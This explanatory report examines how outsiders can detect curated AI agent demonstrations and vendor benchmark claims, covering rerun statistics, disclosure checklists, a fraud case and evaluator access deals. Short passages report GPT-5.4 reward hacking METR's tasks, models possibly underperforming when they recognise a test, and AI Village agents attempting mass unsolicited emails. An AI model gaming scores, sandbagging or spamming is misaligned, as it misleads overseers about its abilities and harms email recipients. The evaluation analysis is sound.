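The harder FrontierCode 2.0 separates models that had scored similarly on version 1.1. The gap between the best and worst of eight models grew from 11 percentage points to 28. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while the open model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, so the company did not design the new version to favor its own model.

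Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November with the announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). NewsBricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, compared with 32.4% for Fable 5.1, 45.5% for Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of Fable 5.2's solutions that maintainers would merge. A solution that misses a blocker scores zero, and one that meets every blocker but has stylistic faults scores less than the maximum of 100%. Fable 5.2 must therefore have met all the blockers in at least 49.1% of its attempts. If the blockers match what maintainers insist on, the share they would merge could be higher than the score.

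The average also depends heavily on which tasks go into it. In the first version, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition ran each model five times at every level of reasoning effort and averaged the five runs, which removes most of the luck. It then reported each model's score at the level where it did best. That is a mild form of selection, though customers can choose the same setting if they pay for it.

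All of the FrontierCode figures come from vendors. Cognition, which designed the test, sells a coding agent, and the figure for Fable 5.2 comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false successes than a rival test, SWE-Bench Pro, but Cognition made that measurement too. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the grading as they could in 2024, when the company published the code Devin had written for SWE-bench.

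## How outsiders can detect curation

How much outsiders can learn about a demonstration depends mostly on what the company lets them see. They usually have a video and some text, and sometimes also code, logs or a product they can buy and test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that even professional evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities often get limited access to a model, limited information and little time.

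### With only the published material

The easiest check is to look in the footage for evidence of each claim in the caption. This was enough to establish that the Upwork video never showed Devin getting paid. Viewers can find careless or inflated wording this way, but they can't tell whether an accurately captioned video shows the best of fifty runs.

Outsiders can treat a disclaimer as a minimum account of the curation, because a company is unlikely to admit to more than there was. In its notices on the Gemini video, Google admitted to choosing favourites, using still images and reducing delays, but left out the typed hints and worked examples. Those came out through Google's own developer post and a reporter who asked the company how it had made the video.

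Outsiders can use on-screen clocks and visible cuts to see how much time an edited video leaves out. The timestamps in Devin's chat window showed that a job presented in a few minutes of video had taken many hours, though not how much of that time Devin spent waiting. A single continuous take, as in Google's later Project Astra videos, rules out hidden cuts, but there may have been many earlier takes.

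Outsiders can compare the task the agent received with the task someone originally requested. This comparison produced the best evidence against Cognition in the Devin case, because the client's full job post was on screen. This doesn't work when the original request or the real prompt is hidden. Viewers of the Gemini film heard a question about the order of the planets and could not know that the typed version included a clue.

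None of these checks reveals how many attempts the company made, so it is always worth asking. Sakana AI eventually published its numbers, but many companies never do. A refusal proves nothing, but a viewer who gets no answer should assume there were several attempts and give the filmed one correspondingly less weight. The company may also have published a success rate elsewhere on its site, as Cognition did for Devin in its technical report.

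### With code or logs

If the company has published the code, the first step is to build and run it on a clean machine. Doing this showed that the version of FastRender that Cursor linked to did not compile, and that a fault in Claude's C compiler stopped "Hello world" from compiling on some computers. But a failed build shows only that one version does not build on one kind of machine.

The project's commit history can show whether earlier versions worked, but it is less reliable evidence of who did the work. People can commit an agent's code under their own names, and an agent can commit a fix that a person dictated. The history of FastRender's repair contained unfamiliar account names, so it was unclear whether a human had stepped in. A hint typed into a chat window does not appear in the code.

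Code can also contradict a description of what the agent did. Brown saw in the client's repository that Devin was fixing its own mistakes, and FastRender's list of libraries disproved the claim that its HTML parser was written from scratch. It is easy to read too much into such a list, as critics did when they dismissed the whole browser as a wrapper.

Logs are the best source for counting interventions. Kapoor and colleagues released the full logs of their iPhone app experiment, which let other people check their decision to blame the agent for only one of the five interventions. They note that publishing logs doesn't make a run repeatable, and that the log of a long task can contain hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Nobody can be sure of finding everything in a log that long. A company can also publish a complete log of its best run and leave out the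 others.

Successful runs need as much scrutiny as failures. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.4 by the evaluator METR, which estimates the longest task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given reliability. The first estimate was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of its successes by reward hacking, or exploiting a shortcut in the task or its scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

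### With the product

An outsider who can use the agent should first run the demonstrated task several times with the exact prompt shown in the video. Repeated failure suggests that the company picked a lucky run, supplied a hidden prompt or helped the agent. Repeated success rules out a lucky run, but the company may still have chosen a task that the agent does unusually well.

The next step is to change details that shouldn't matter, such as the city in a travel booking or the names of files in a programming job. An agent that has memorised the answer, or relies on some quirk of the original, will do worse on the variants. Gemini 3 Pro's score on the cup game, for example, collapsed once researchers removed the clips with distinctive cups. If the tester makes the changes too small, the agent can still pass without being able to do much else.

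Outsiders can detect a favourable choice of tasks only by testing the agent on new ones. The tester should write down the task list, the number of attempts and the standard for success before the first run, and then report every result. The test of web agents on 300 new tasks followed most of these steps, and it found different success rates for two products whose developers had reported nearly identical scores. Answer.AI tested Devin less formally, choosing tasks as it went along, but it reported the results of all twenty.

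### How many reruns are enough

A video seldom comes with a success rate, so the tester first has to decide what rate it implies. Suppose that rate is 80% and the tester runs the agent five times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of no successes is 0.2^5, or 0.03%, and the chance of exactly one is 5 × 0.8 × 0.2^4, or 0.64%. A tester who sees one success or none can reasonably reject the 80% rate, because the combined probability is only 0.67%. Two successes are more ambiguous, because an 80% agent will get two or fewer about 5.8% of the time.

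A small rerun will usually expose a very weak agent but often miss a mediocre one. The table gives a threshold for each number of attempts, and an agent with a true success rate of 80% has at most a 1% chance of scoring at or below it.

| Attempts | Result that counts against 80% | Chance of that result if the true rate is 80% | If it is 50% | If it is 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 success or fewer | 0.7% | 19% | 84% |
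| 10 | 4 or fewer | 0.6% | 38% | 99% |
| 20 | 11 or fewer | 1.0% | 75% | over 99.9% |

At the success rate users saw in the winter of 2024, five attempts would usually have been enough to show that Devin was less reliable than its demonstrations suggested. A five-attempt test would miss an agent that succeeds half the time about four times in five, and even a twenty-attempt test would miss it a quarter of the time.

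If every attempt fails, the tester can calculate the highest success rate that remains plausible. An agent with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. It is rough for very small samples. For five failures, the short formula gives a bound of 60% and the exact one gives 45%. For twenty failures, they give 15% and 14%. Devin failed all five of Answer.AI's tasks on existing projects, which is compatible with any success rate up to 45%. Even twenty failures would not quite have ruled out the 13.86% that Cognition reported.

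These calculations also assume that the attempts don't share a cause of failure, such as a website that blocks the agent. When some attempts succeed and others fail, a Wilson interval replaces the 3/n rule.

### False alarms

A failed rerun doesn't prove that a company curated its demonstration. The tester may have used a different model, as when journalists tried a question from the Gemini film on Bard. Companies also change products without renaming them. A late rerun can hide curation too, because the product may have improved since the video or the answer may have appeared online. Kapoor and colleagues warn that agents can find more information on the internet over time, so results from the same test a year later are no longer comparable.

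Prompts, scaffolds and budgets cause subtler problems. OpenAI notes that a scaffold that saves the agent's progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler one. It cites a test of hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

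OpenAI sells models, so it benefits when testers use the set-up that makes its models look best. OpenAI's point about set-up is still correct, but it gives companies an easy excuse, because they can blame any failed rerun on the wrong set-up. That excuse is credible only if the company has published the right set-up. OpenAI also asks outside testers of its models to include a run in Codex, its own coding agent, because users are likely to rely on it. This is a sensible rule for demonstrations generally, since customers care about the version on sale.

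Some failures result from the test rather than a lack of ability. The task may be impossible, as one of Answer.AI's was, or the agent may refuse it for safety reasons. A model could also do badly on purpose if it recognised a test, though the evidence for this is weak so far. According to OpenAI, the evaluator Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reasons to think high scores might block its release. The model showed signs of recognising an evaluation in 52% of those samples but still answered correctly.

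Critics who want an agent to fail can also cherry-pick, by choosing tasks that nobody could do well. A good safeguard is to have a person or a rival agent attempt the same tasks. METR did something similar when it asked software maintainers to judge human-written code alongside the agents' code.

Selective reporting can distort critics' results just as it distorts developers' demonstrations. If a hundred people each run an agent with an 80% success rate five times, there is a 49% chance that at least one of them sees one success or none. That person has the most interesting result to post, and the other ninety-nine may post nothing. Judging a viral failure, like judging a viral success, therefore requires knowing how many attempts were made in total.

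### What an honest demonstration reports

Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every published trial of this kind lacked at least one important element, such as a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human help or public logs. They recommend stating what the trial measures, recording interventions, analysing and releasing the logs, monitoring the agent live, rehearsing first, and reporting the cost. Live monitoring is mainly a safety measure. In an earlier project, AI Village, agents had tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

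OpenAI wants reports to describe the system tested and the number of attempts as well. Neither source asks how a company chose its task, but a demonstration of a single task needs that too. Put together, an honest demonstration would report:

1. What it is meant to show, and what counted as success. "The agent can do this" and "the agent usually does this" are different claims.
2. How the company chose the task, and how many other tasks it tried.
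3. The full prompt and every file the agent received.
4. The model version, scaffold, tools, and limits on time and spending.
5. The number of attempts, including rehearsals, and what people changed between them.
6. Each human input during the run, with the time and the reason.
7. The logs, with passwords and private data removed.
8. The cost and duration, including those of failed attempts.

All this, apart from the logs, would fit on a page. A company may have good reasons to withhold some of it, since a prompt can be commercially valuable, but it has much less reason to withhold the number of attempts, which would help viewers most.

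The cost item is more useful when given as cost per success, as OpenAI also recommends. An agent that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 14% of the time costs about $71 per success on average. That may still be cheap if failures are easy to spot.

### What developers disclose

Most developers publish far less than this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, covers what was public about 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. Only nine had published capability benchmark scores. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents and documented such testing for just three: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. Those figures come from the safety part of the index, so the third-party tests may not have measured success rates.

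Ten of the 30 agents showed users their reasoning and a detailed trace of their actions, and another six showed a summary of their reasoning. Developers published the scaffold code for seven agents and kept the other 23 fully closed. For most of these agents, an outsider therefore has to rely on the company's own material or test the product as a customer.

The AI Agent Index records what companies disclose about their agents and does not measure how well the agents perform. According to its *Further Details*, the researchers used only public information and ran no experiments. A company may have tested its agent thoroughly and kept the results private. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The index is nearly a year old. It covers only general-purpose agents, so it does not include Devin or Cursor.

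### When investigators can demand the records

Outsiders who rerun a product cannot tell whether people are secretly doing the agent's work. The American shopping app Nate promised to use AI to complete purchases on any online shop. In April 2025 US prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They say that call-centre workers in the Philippines completed the orders by hand, and the app's automation rate was "effectively zero" according to the indictment (Inside Retail, *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*). Morris (2025) adds in *The Justice Department has indicted the former CEO of a shopping app* that some of the workers were in Romania.

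If manual teams were completing Nate's orders, a sceptical customer could have placed twenty test orders, received twenty parcels and concluded that the AI was excellent. The Justice Department says that Nate later built bots to automate some transactions and used them alongside the manual teams. Such a mixture is even harder to detect from outside. Long or irregular delays might have raised suspicion but would not have proved anything.

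Investigators can demand a company's internal records. In an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq, the law firm McMillan lists the questions investigators ask after the event, including what worked, what people did manually and whether the company concealed failure rates. The firm says the answers are usually in emails, chat messages, engineering tickets and test logs.

This method is powerful but slow. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's notice of its parallel civil suit, *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), dates the alleged deception from spring 2019 to December 2022. The regulator sued more than two years after that period ended, by which time Nate had raised over $42 million from investors. Public reporting seems to include no plea, verdict or settlement, so the accusations remain unproven.

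Most curated videos are also unlikely to lead to legal action. Prosecutors have to show that someone lied to investors, and choosing a flattering run falls well short of that. According to McMillan's article, careful wording can mislead without being plainly false, which makes such cases exceptionally difficult. The advertising watchdog that looked into the Gemini film closed its inquiry without deciding whether the film was misleading.

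### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies can also give outsiders internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the company's understanding of its systems and that of evaluators.

Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR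 may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information. Anthropic's newest evaluators have fewer rights and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

These terms followed a dispute over the evaluators' reports. Two people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve whole reports. Both companies still choose who evaluates them.

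In a separate review, METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and compared the company's public risk report with a private version. It concluded that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's development had sped up, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. No outsider could have learned that by testing the released models. But Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, and one of the company's founders acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

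OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assignment, they can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the narrow assignments and the lack of access to OpenAI's internal chat. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

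The four assignments are about whether models misbehave and whether OpenAI would notice, not about product demonstrations. But the same access would be ideal for detecting curation, because an assessor could read the logs of every attempt, including the ones the company left out.

The public is less certain to hear about it. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a launch video had taken forty attempts, an assessor under those terms would need the logs or OpenAI's confirmation before reporting the number. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, the assessor could report that OpenAI had declined.
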